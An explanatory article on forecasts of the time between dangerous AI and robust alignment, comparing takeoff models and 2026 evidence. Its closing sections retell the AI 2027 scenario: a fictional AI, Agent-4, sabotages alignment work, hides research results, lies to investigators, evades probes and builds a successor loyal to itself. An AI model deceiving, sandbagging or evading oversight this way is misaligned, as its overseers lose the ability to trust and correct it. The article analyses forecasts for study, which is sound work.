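# Estimates of the time between dangerous AI and robust alignment or defense

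## What is being estimated, and how to read a gap in years from a source

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. This is difficult when a system is more capable than its developers, because they can no longer check its work by redoing it. *Robust alignment* means methods that work reliably even then, and nobody has such methods yet. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. It notes that researchers expect most current techniques to work only over a limited range of capabilities, and that many commentators see safety research advancing substantially more slowly than capabilities.

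If those commentators are right, someone will be able to build a dangerous AI system before anyone can align it or defend against it. *The gap* is the time from when someone can build such a system until robust alignment or adequate defense is available. Published figures run from months to a decade or more, and much of that spread comes from people timing different events.

### Why the order matters

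Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the case for worry in six premises, one of which is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned systems that still look attractive to deploy. This difference in difficulty becomes a gap in time once developers can build the misaligned systems but not the aligned ones. During that gap, every developer able to build the misaligned systems is another chance for things to go wrong, and the number of such developers grows. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, supposed that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can too, though he offered no derivation for the figure. He argued that restraint by the leaders only postpones the deadline as long as chips and algorithms keep improving for everyone else. The chance of catastrophe therefore grows with the length of the gap, at a rate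 that depends on how many developers there are and how careful they are.

Much of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith about AI risk is about duration. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) argued that things could end badly even if alignment is not extraordinarily hard, if it takes longer than the time between the first team having a sufficiently capable AGI and someone deploying one. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 77%, against Carlsmith's roughly 5%, and said most of his remaining hope came from having more time than he expected. Carlsmith replied that he expects years of useful work on systems already capable enough for researchers to learn about the real problem from them, and long delays before anyone gives such systems serious power.

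The gap is different from the window Soares describes. Both start when a dangerous system becomes possible, but his window ends at the first reckless deployment, while the gap ends when the safety work is done. On his account, people survive if the gap is shorter than the window.

Other researchers doubt that there will be much of a gap. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models. The same article quotes Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. In his view, new models cost too much for any one of them to confer a decisive advantage. If they are right, each generation of AI will get its safeguards at about the time it needs them. The argument assumes that early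 failures remain survivable and that lessons from a weaker model carry over to a stronger one, and Yudkowsky denies both.

### Where the clock starts

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry that people could cause a catastrophe by turning extremely powerful AI into a weapon or by losing control of it. The gap in years starts at a different event for each. For weapons, it starts when a model can give a malicious amateur expert-level help with, say, a pathogen. Such a model needs no goals of its own and may be mediocre at much else. For loss of control, the gap starts when an AI could take over if it were misaligned, which presumably happens later.

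Many forecasters date milestones in the automation of AI research rather than either of these events, on the theory that dangerous systems follow soon after. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a median date for this of mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for his colleague Eli Lifland. The group also forecasts a more demanding milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median for that is 2030, according to the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Kokotajlo's forecasts therefore provide two possible starting points for the gap, about two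 years apart.

Ord prefers a third threshold, AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. Part of the gap of nearly ten years between that date and Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder exists because the two men are dating different milestones. Ord himself complains that people use terms such as AGI and superintelligence so differently that their timelines are hard to compare.

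The starting point can shift even within one conversation. Soares's window starts when the first team has a sufficiently capable AGI. But he also describes an "endgame" that might last three months or three years, and that is already under way by the time AI contributes significantly to AI progress. Quoting the three years as his estimate of the window would include time before the window starts.

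### Where the clock stops

The earliest plausible stopping point is the discovery of a method that works, but the time needed to reach it depends heavily on what counts as part of the discovery. In his list, Yudkowsky wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. (Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.) Without the textbook, he thought a hundred years of unlimited retries would be enough to learn which ideas were right. By his figures, finding the ideas would take up nearly all of the total time.

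Confirming that an alignment method works may take longer than finding it. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even three hundred years of theorizing about artificial superintelligence (ASI) would very likely end in the wrong answer. It compares this to astronomy, where scholars agreed that the Sun went around the Earth until Galileo's telescope gave them evidence they could not ignore. With superintelligence, it argues, the corresponding evidence would be a catastrophe that leaves nobody to revise the theory. If that is correct, and the gap closes only when a method has been verified, then waiting will not close it unless someone finds a safe way to test. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes a milder version of the problem, in which developers use weaker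 AIs to help align stronger ones, end up unsure whether it worked, and then have to gamble on deployment or block it.

When one company has a verified alignment method, other companies may still not be using it. *Success without dignity* separates the "initial alignment problem" of building the first very powerful yet safe systems from the "deployment problem" of keeping anyone in the world from deploying irrecoverably dangerous ones after that. According to the essay, the initial problem could plausibly be easy for AI at about human level, or fiendishly hard. If it is easy, the gap could be close to zero when measured to the first safe system, but could still last years when measured to the point where every developer uses the method.

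For weapons, the gap closes when defenses are in place, such as repaired software or stockpiled vaccines. Alignment isn't enough because a perfectly aligned model does what its developer intends, even when the developer intends harm. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes the possibility that new technologies give small groups extreme destructive power without giving everyone else matching protection.

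The estimated gap also depends on how safe a source requires AI to be. Yudkowsky, despite his pessimism, said in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Most people would not call that robust, and a source that uses that standard will report an earlier end to the gap than one that requires reliability.

An invented forecaster shows how far these choices reach. Suppose she expects expert-level help with weapons in January 2028, automated coding in January 2029, automated AI research in January 2030 and an AI able to take over in January 2031. She expects someone to find an alignment method in July 2031 and to verify it by January 2033. Defenses against AI-assisted weapons are in place by January 2034, and every developer uses the alignment method by January 2035. Her gap, in years, is then any of the following:

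| Clock starts at | Method found | Method verified | Defenses in place | Every developer uses the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with weapons | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Automated coding | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Automated AI research | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| AI able to take over | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Her opinions are the same in every cell, but the gap still ranges from six months to seven years. Several of the pairings make little sense, because the start and end points have to concern the same danger. For example, a gap that starts when AI can help with weapons and ends when a company finds an alignment method isn't useful, because the method doesn't remedy the weapons danger.

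### Required time, available time and the gap

Two other quantities often pass for the gap. *Required time* is how long someone thinks the alignment or defense work would take, counted from a stated starting point. *Available time* is how long they think there is, from the same starting point, before someone builds a dangerous system. If developers build such a system as soon as they can, then

gap = required time − available time.

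Suppose that in January 2027, alignment is nine years away and a dangerous system is five years away. The gap is four years, from January 2032 to January 2036. If the dangerous system is instead twelve years away, the gap is minus three years, meaning that alignment comes three years before the dangerous system. Calculating the gap requires both estimates, so "alignment will take nine years" or "we have five years left" is not enough on its own.

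The common starting point matters because people often count alignment work from the arrival of capable AI assistants. Suppose someone says that AI will be able to do alignment research in January 2030, that the work will then take two years, and that a dangerous system will arrive in January 2031. Counted from January 2027, the dangerous system is four years away and alignment is five, so the dangerous system arrives one year before alignment. Comparing the four years with the two years of work would wrongly put alignment two years ahead, because the work does not start until 2030.

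Real forecasts are spread over many years, so the gap is too. Apart Research's *Safety timelines* (2022) describes a meeting in London where fourteen people drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard. Very few of them had ever thought about when alignment would be solved, and the dates those few gave ended at 2037. Apart Research drew random dates from a bell curve centered on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, and compared each with a random date from a public AGI forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. Alignment came first in about 59% of the draws, making the gap negative in those cases.

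A commenter objected that the calculation treats the two dates as independent, which they are unlikely to be. Progress in AI gives alignment researchers better models to study and better tools, so if AGI arrives early, alignment will probably come somewhat earlier too. Apart Research agreed that such effects exist and said the figure was only an illustration. The calculation also relies on a Metaculus forecast for "weak AGI". If weak AGI is not yet dangerous, the calculation puts the arrival of dangerous AI too early and understates the chance that alignment comes first.

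### Explicit and implicit estimates

An explicit estimate states the interval directly, and Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, comes close to giving one. He compared a responsible project that hurries where it can with a reckless one that cuts every possible corner, giving both the same ideas and similar computing resources. He proposed that the responsible project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. The gap is therefore at least one year if the reckless project takes two years, and at least two years if it takes ten. These minimums are rather low because his responsible project only has to keep its chance of success above 25%. His evidence is mainly analogies to projects such as space probes and secure operating systems, where strong safety demands usually add at least that much time.

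Most estimates are implicit. The source gives dates for both the danger and the remedy, or a date for one and a duration for the other, and the reader has to subtract. One example is a post on the forum LessWrong about planning alignment research. Its author assumed a 10% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a civilizational scale) by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2051, and planned for the earlier date to be cautious. He allowed five years to turn a "whiteboard solution", a first sketch of the idea, into something people use, so the sketch was due by 2031. Because projects usually overrun, he halved the remaining time and set a target of 2026. He chose all the numbers for illustration, so they aren't evidence of when anything will happen.

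The post works backwards from a gap of zero. The idea has to arrive by 2031 to be in use by 2036, the 10th-percentile date in the AI forecast. Each year of delay after that adds a year to the gap. If the idea arrives in 2035, it is in use by 2040, so the gap is four years measured from 2036 and minus eleven measured from the 2051 median. The sign of the gap therefore depends on which percentile of the AI forecast one subtracts. Subtracting an early date for AI from a median date for alignment gives the gap if AI arrives early, which is reasonable to plan for but a poor guide to what the author expects.

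The two dates also have to be based on the same scenario. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This assumption makes its dates for dangerous AI early. If a reader subtracts one of them from an alignment date that another forecaster estimated by assuming a long pause, the result is a large gap that neither forecaster predicted.

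## How much time takeoff models leave

Calculating a gap requires an estimate of the available time, and takeoff models provide the most detailed ones. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. A takeoff model simulates this period and estimates its length, usually as a median with a very wide range. The central estimates below run from about one year to about three. None of the models has a variable for alignment progress, so the required time must be estimated separately.

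### How a takeoff model works

Developers improve AI by using more computing power ("compute") and by finding better software, meaning algorithms and data that get more ability out of the same compute. Most takeoff models focus on software because new chips take a long time to design and manufacture, whereas a developer can use a better algorithm in the next training run. AI speeds up software research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. If this loop keeps accelerating without any extra compute or human researchers, it is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

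The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with humans alone. In *AI 2027*, a multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as in a week and a half without it. A high multiplier can be short-lived. The scenario's appendix gives the example of a training cost that has been halving every year. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but if human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AIs would run out after 18 to 37 days. The multiplier also covers only algorithms, which account for about half of recent progress. With compute growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve only about five times as fast.

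The loop is slowed because improvements get harder to find and researchers need compute to test their ideas. Modelers describe the growing difficulty with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Each time the total effort so far doubles, the AIs' research speed doubles *r* times. Once AIs do all the research, each doubling of speed needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last one, but the researchers are now twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that each doubling is quicker than the one before if *r* is above 1, while if *r* is below 1, each is slower and progress fades over time.

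Small differences in *r* have large effects. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times faster, then take:

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 15 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |

This is a simplification, because *r* falls as software approaches its limits and compute normally keeps growing. But forecasters have used the values in the top three rows, so people who agree about how the loop works can still disagree widely about how long it takes.

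### From Davidson's model to AI 2027

Most later models build on Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate 100%. His best guess was that the 100% AI would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) as the 20% AI. He simulated how fast investment and automation would supply it. The median was three years, with about half a year on aggressive assumptions and sixteen years on conservative ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after the 100% point.

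With its original settings, Davidson's model put AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, starts at a later stage of AI development and predicts faster progress. They assumed that a company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and that its training compute stays fixed from then on. With 5% of its compute, this company could run thirty times as many coding agents as it has human researchers, each working thirty times as fast as its best coder. For each later milestone, they estimated how long humans alone would need to reach it, and then how much AI would speed them up.

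| Milestone | Median date (80% range) | Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
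| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

AI 2027's takeoff model gives a median of thirteen months from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. In the story, this takes nine months, from March to December 2027, because the team kept adjusting the forecast after settling the plot. People often quote the story's nine months as the model's forecast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years in the table by supposing that humans would need ten years of research to automate a researcher of median ability at the company, and five more to match the best one. Those five years increase total effort by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. They defined the next jump as twice as large, so effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. With a multiplier that climbs from 25 to 250 during the jump, the 19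 years shrink to about four months. If humans need ten years instead of five to get from the median researcher to the best, which is well within the range Kokotajlo and Lifland consider likely, the next jump takes humans 60 years instead of 19.

There is little evidence for the multipliers. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first listed the ways it would help and multiplied the effects together, which gave 417. They thought this was too high and turned to surveys, which gave 26 and 24. One of the surveys asked eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and another asked five current or former employees of AI companies. The two survey-based estimates are close, but both start from a few people's guesses about a situation nobody has experienced.

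*AI 2027* estimated that it would take about a year to go from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone at everything. It gave a plausible range of about ten weeks to five years, or up to five times faster or slower. The simulation's 80% range is much wider, from three months to more than seventy years. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected the jump from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher to take a year, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expected four months.

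### The disagreement over returns to research

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply an *r* of about 4. Davidson used 2 in 2022 and had lowered it to 1.2 by 2025. They disagree mostly about how to count improvements that let AI do something new. Davidson mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new system. That number could be far larger, because some methods can't match the new system with any amount of compute. Their example is that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the top chess programs. Davidson doubles his *r* to allow for this, which they consider insufficient.

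Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, critics at the research group Epoch AI, give a lower estimate of *r* than Davidson does. They argued that *r* is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the compute and data that experiments need. Even if *r* starts above 1, they expect it to fall below 1 soon afterwards, limiting the gain in efficiency to less than tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that these constraints matter but think *r* will stay well above 1.

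Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, suggests that takeoff models may be wrong to describe AI progress with a single number. Such a model implies that enough freshman computer-science majors could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on language models. Tadepalli separates *efficiency*, the research that AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Efficiency gains alone eventually stall, because the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress. On this view, the length of takeoff depends heavily on how soon AI learns the last few research tasks, which is hard to predict from past trends in efficiency.

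In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how much progress AI would make after fully automating AI research. Their main parameters are the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, how quickly returns diminish as more AIs work in parallel, and *r*. They gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. These are years of total AI progress at recent rates, including the contribution of compute.

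The time this leaves depends on how much ordinary progress separates automated research from a dangerous system. There is about a 60% chance that less than a year is available if the gap is three years' worth of progress, and about a 20% chance if it is ten years' worth, before counting any growth in compute. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them agreed that the limits of software are much more uncertain than the simulations allow, and that it would be fair to put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

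### The AI Futures Model and its updates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* forecast with a model in which takeoff is usually slower. Its main change is to treat coding separately from *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, AI automates coding first, at a milestone called the Automated Coder. After that, more coding helps less and less, because the AI company doesn't have enough compute to run all the experiments it can write. Further acceleration depends mainly on whether the AIs' research taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce.

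In the median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8 in the table above. The AI Futures Project puts the ratio of successive doubling times in the old forecast at about 0.7, so each doubling took 30% less time than the last. (The simple formula gives 0.59 for the old forecast's headline *r* of 4, so that forecast was a little less explosive than its *r* suggests.) Doublings get faster in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* forecast.

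Takeoff is still faster than these ratios suggest, because compute grows in the new model. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years, so his median is between one and three years. With his settings, the model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised both numbers mainly because the model leaves out how AI may also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo also shifted his forecast toward faster takeoff, though he said he trusts the model less on takeoff than on when takeoff will begin.

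Kokotajlo and Lifland's largest disagreement about takeoff is over how quickly AI research taste improves as effective compute grows, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's median estimate is 3 on the model's scale, while Lifland's was 2.1 until he raised it to 2.3 in summer 2026. Nobody has yet observed AI research taste improving beyond the human range, so they extrapolate from how fast AI has moved through that range on other skills.

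In this model, an earlier takeoff also tends to be faster. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% are more explosive than the *AI 2027* forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. If this pattern is right, the available time is shortest when people have had the least time to prepare. Kokotajlo isn't sure that it is, because companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute if takeoff comes late, which could make it extremely fast.

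The updates in 2026 changed the starting date of takeoff more than its length. Much of the change came from *time horizons*, which measure how long a task an AI can complete with a given reliability, based on the time a skilled human would need. In the first update, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. This was one reason both men's median dates for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier.

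The summer update moved those dates slightly earlier and made takeoff somewhat slower. Earlier versions assumed that a new algorithm helped as soon as researchers found it. The update includes the time a company needs to train a model with it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A third forecaster on the team added a 25% chance of unknown bottlenecks that would put at least six months between the Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. The AI Futures Project also compared events with *AI 2027* and found them moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

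### Compute, bottlenecks and the starting date

The length of takeoff depends most on *r*, and next on how much a shortage of compute slows research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. It is unclear whether they do. If small experiments remain informative about large models, a company can keep learning with the chips it has.

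Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much research speed depends on compute by informally polling six AI safety researchers. The median answer was that a researcher with a tenth of the compute would work at 60% of the usual speed. They lowered this to 40% because research at the leading companies probably depends more on compute. They then considered what would happen if every researcher thought thirty times faster. With the same chips, each would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, so research would go only about seven times faster. If they had kept the 60% figure, this speedup, which is one of the main inputs to their forecast, would have been about fourteen times.

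A related objection relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If 10% of researchers' time goes to something AI can't accelerate, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also choose better experiments. If running experiments takes half the time and can't go any faster, but researchers learn three times as much from each one, progress triples even if nothing else speeds up. This answers the strict version of the argument, but only if AI can become that much better than humans at choosing experiments. Researchers also can't run all experiments in parallel, since some depend on the results of others. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report concluding that such limits could delay an explosion even with millions of automated researchers.

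The date when takeoff starts can matter more than all of this if available time is counted from today. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on one parameter, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project had similar worries, and in summer 2026 it gave the most weight to a different measure, *coding uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. Its three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, produced similar dates, which is reassuring, although the forecasters chose the inputs to all three.

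### What happened in 2026

The clearest evidence concerns coding. METR, which measures how well AI handles long tasks, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models completed tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. The trend is slightly faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in the spring, and if it continues, takeoff starts somewhat earlier than they thought.

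Estimates of coding uplift vary much more. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo settled on 2. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. With a starting uplift of 1.2, it takes 33 months. With a starting uplift of 4 and the 3.5-month doubling time that the AI Futures Project derived from Anthropic's surveys, it takes nine months.

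Results for research as a whole are more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models. Tadepalli is concerned about this situation, in which agents improve rapidly at some tasks while others hold up the work. The overall success rate is still rising quickly, so agents may soon improve at the lagging tasks too.

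Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed one model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. But in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

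These statements conflict less than they seem to. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress may have stayed steady only because AI helped. The AI Futures Project had modeled current progress as if humans alone were producing it, but dropped that assumption in the summer because AI was already making a noticeable difference. Still, DeepMind's steady index is evidence against a large speedup from AI. If AI had made research five times faster, the index should have shown it.

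Research taste is the hardest part to judge. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Using thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. But in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. Takeoff requires AI that can both choose experiments well and invent new methods, and choosing well is probably the easier of the two when answers are easy to check.

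Overall, the evidence supports a multiplier that is above 1 and growing but still modest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly concludes that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Little of this evidence bears on the value of *r* after AIs take over the research, which matters most for the length of takeoff.

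### From available time to a gap

These models track capabilities and the resources that produce them, and none has a variable for alignment. Davidson's model includes compute, investment and automated tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland's includes research effort and multipliers, and the AI Futures Model adds research taste. Davidson and Houlden's parameters also all concern capabilities. The closest any of this work comes to an alignment variable is a remark in the AI Futures Project's summer update that "epistemics and alignment" might become the bottleneck for automated coding, since uplift will grow more slowly if companies can't trust their AIs' work. Slower growth would lengthen the available time, but the remark doesn't include an estimate of how long alignment takes.

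To estimate the gap, a reader therefore needs a separate estimate of how long alignment will take, and has to decide whether takeoff speeds up alignment research. Suppose alignment would take humans alone another twenty years from March 2027. In the *AI 2027* forecast, AI research advances by roughly four years' worth of human work by July 2027 and another nineteen by November. If alignment research speeds up just as much, the twenty years of work are done by about November 2027, five months before superintelligence arrives in April 2028, so the gap is negative. If the danger instead starts with the superhuman AI researcher in July, the gap is about four months.

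If AI doesn't speed up alignment research at all, the work takes until March 2047, about nineteen years after superintelligence arrives in the same takeoff forecast.

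## Why AI 2027 has alignment solved in months

Unlike the takeoff forecast behind it, the story in *AI 2027* gives dates for alignment as well as capabilities. In one of its two endings, a company has an aligned system about three months after it stops to deal with a misaligned one. That is very fast for an unsolved problem, and the timing is based more on the plot than on any estimate of how hard alignment is.

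### How the scenario came to have two endings

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and got feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

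The race ending of AI 2027 was written first and was considered the most plausible. The slowdown ending was then written from the same branching point by asking what would most likely leave humans in control instead. It therefore describes how people might solve alignment if things go well, and is not a forecast of how long alignment will take.

*AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland explained why the slowdown is so short in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. Nothing they wrote seemed realistic, because a longer slowdown needed geopolitical assumptions they found hard to believe. In effect, they based the time alignment takes in the scenario on how long a slowdown they found plausible. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, allows years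 for alignment.

The team worked out the AIs' goals at each stage on a whiteboard rather than modeling alignment. Lifland said he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well.

### The vote in October 2027

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By September 2027 its best model, Agent-4, makes AI research 70 times faster than it would be with humans alone. Agent-4 has goals of its own and is secretly planning to align its successor to itself.

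OpenBrain's safety researchers notice warning signs. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks. Separate experiments show that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect scheming in a model or train it away. None of this is proof, since the probes also produce false alarms.

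The researchers want to shelve Agent-4 and have an older model help design a more transparent one. But DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind, helped by the theft of an earlier OpenBrain model. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo. A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to carry on in the other.

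### The slowdown as an alignment timetable

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain builds four new systems in six months.

| System | Date | Progress multiplier | Alignment | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 | Misaligned, but humans can read its reasoning | The written reasoning is the real reasoning |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About 70 | Aligned, and humans can read its reasoning | Rapid trial and error finds a training method that works |
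| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 | Apparently aligned, but only Safer-2 can read its reasoning | An aligned AI can oversee a smarter one |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not stated | Apparently aligned, and superintelligent | The evidence for its safety, mostly written by AIs, is sound |

The multiplier for Safer-2 is an inference from a footnote, which puts its performance at roughly the level of Agent-4 in October.

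Agent-4, a superhuman AI, has already done one of the hardest parts of the alignment work. OpenBrain discovers this after bringing in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its alignment expertise. They cut off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They learn that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of working out what a neural network is computing, and has been hiding the results, which humans can understand.

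Safer-1 reasons in English, whereas Agent-4 reasons in strings of numbers that humans can't read. OpenBrain also has software paraphrase Safer-1's reasoning, which makes it harder to hide messages in the wording. Safer-1's training is otherwise much the same as Agent-4's, so it is still misaligned, but the researchers would notice any substantial plotting. This works only if a system that speeds up research twentyfold still puts the reasoning that matters in its English text.

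Hundreds more alignment researchers join in December. They try one training method after another, read each resulting model's reasoning, compare its goals with the intended ones and adjust the method. The scenario suggests they might spend 40% of the compute budget on alignment training instead of 1%. By January this produces Safer-2. This assumes that a workable method is close enough to the ones they are already trying to be found in a few weeks of trial and error, and that they can recognize success. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a similar approach in practice, with a top priority on catching and fixing misalignment in early AGI even if nobody can solve alignment outright.

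Safer-3 goes back to a more powerful design like Agent-4's. Humans can no longer follow its reasoning, so they rely on Safer-2 to follow it, and each later system oversees the next in the same way. Agent-3 fails at this job earlier in the story when it oversees Agent-4, but Agent-3 was already misaligned and Safer-2 isn't, so the whole chain depends on Safer-2 being aligned.

By April, when Safer-4 arrives, the alignment team can't keep up. Opinions are mixed on whether the AIs are aligned, and some people beg for more time. OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind. According to AXRP, Lifland said the humans in this ending never become confident that their methods work, and the methods just turn out to work.

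If the gap starts with Agent-4 in September 2027, it lasts about four months until Safer-2, or seven until Safer-4. Neither figure includes strong verification. At least one developer never closes the gap. DeepCent's AI is still misaligned in July 2028, when it secretly negotiates with Safer-4 and accepts a minority share of the resources in space. Humanity survives because the aligned superintelligence has the stronger bargaining position.

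### Alignment in the race ending

If the committee votes to carry on, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that stop the warning signs without removing the problem. Agent-4 then has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, against about ten human alignment researchers and an older AI whose judgment they can't trust. By November it has built Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

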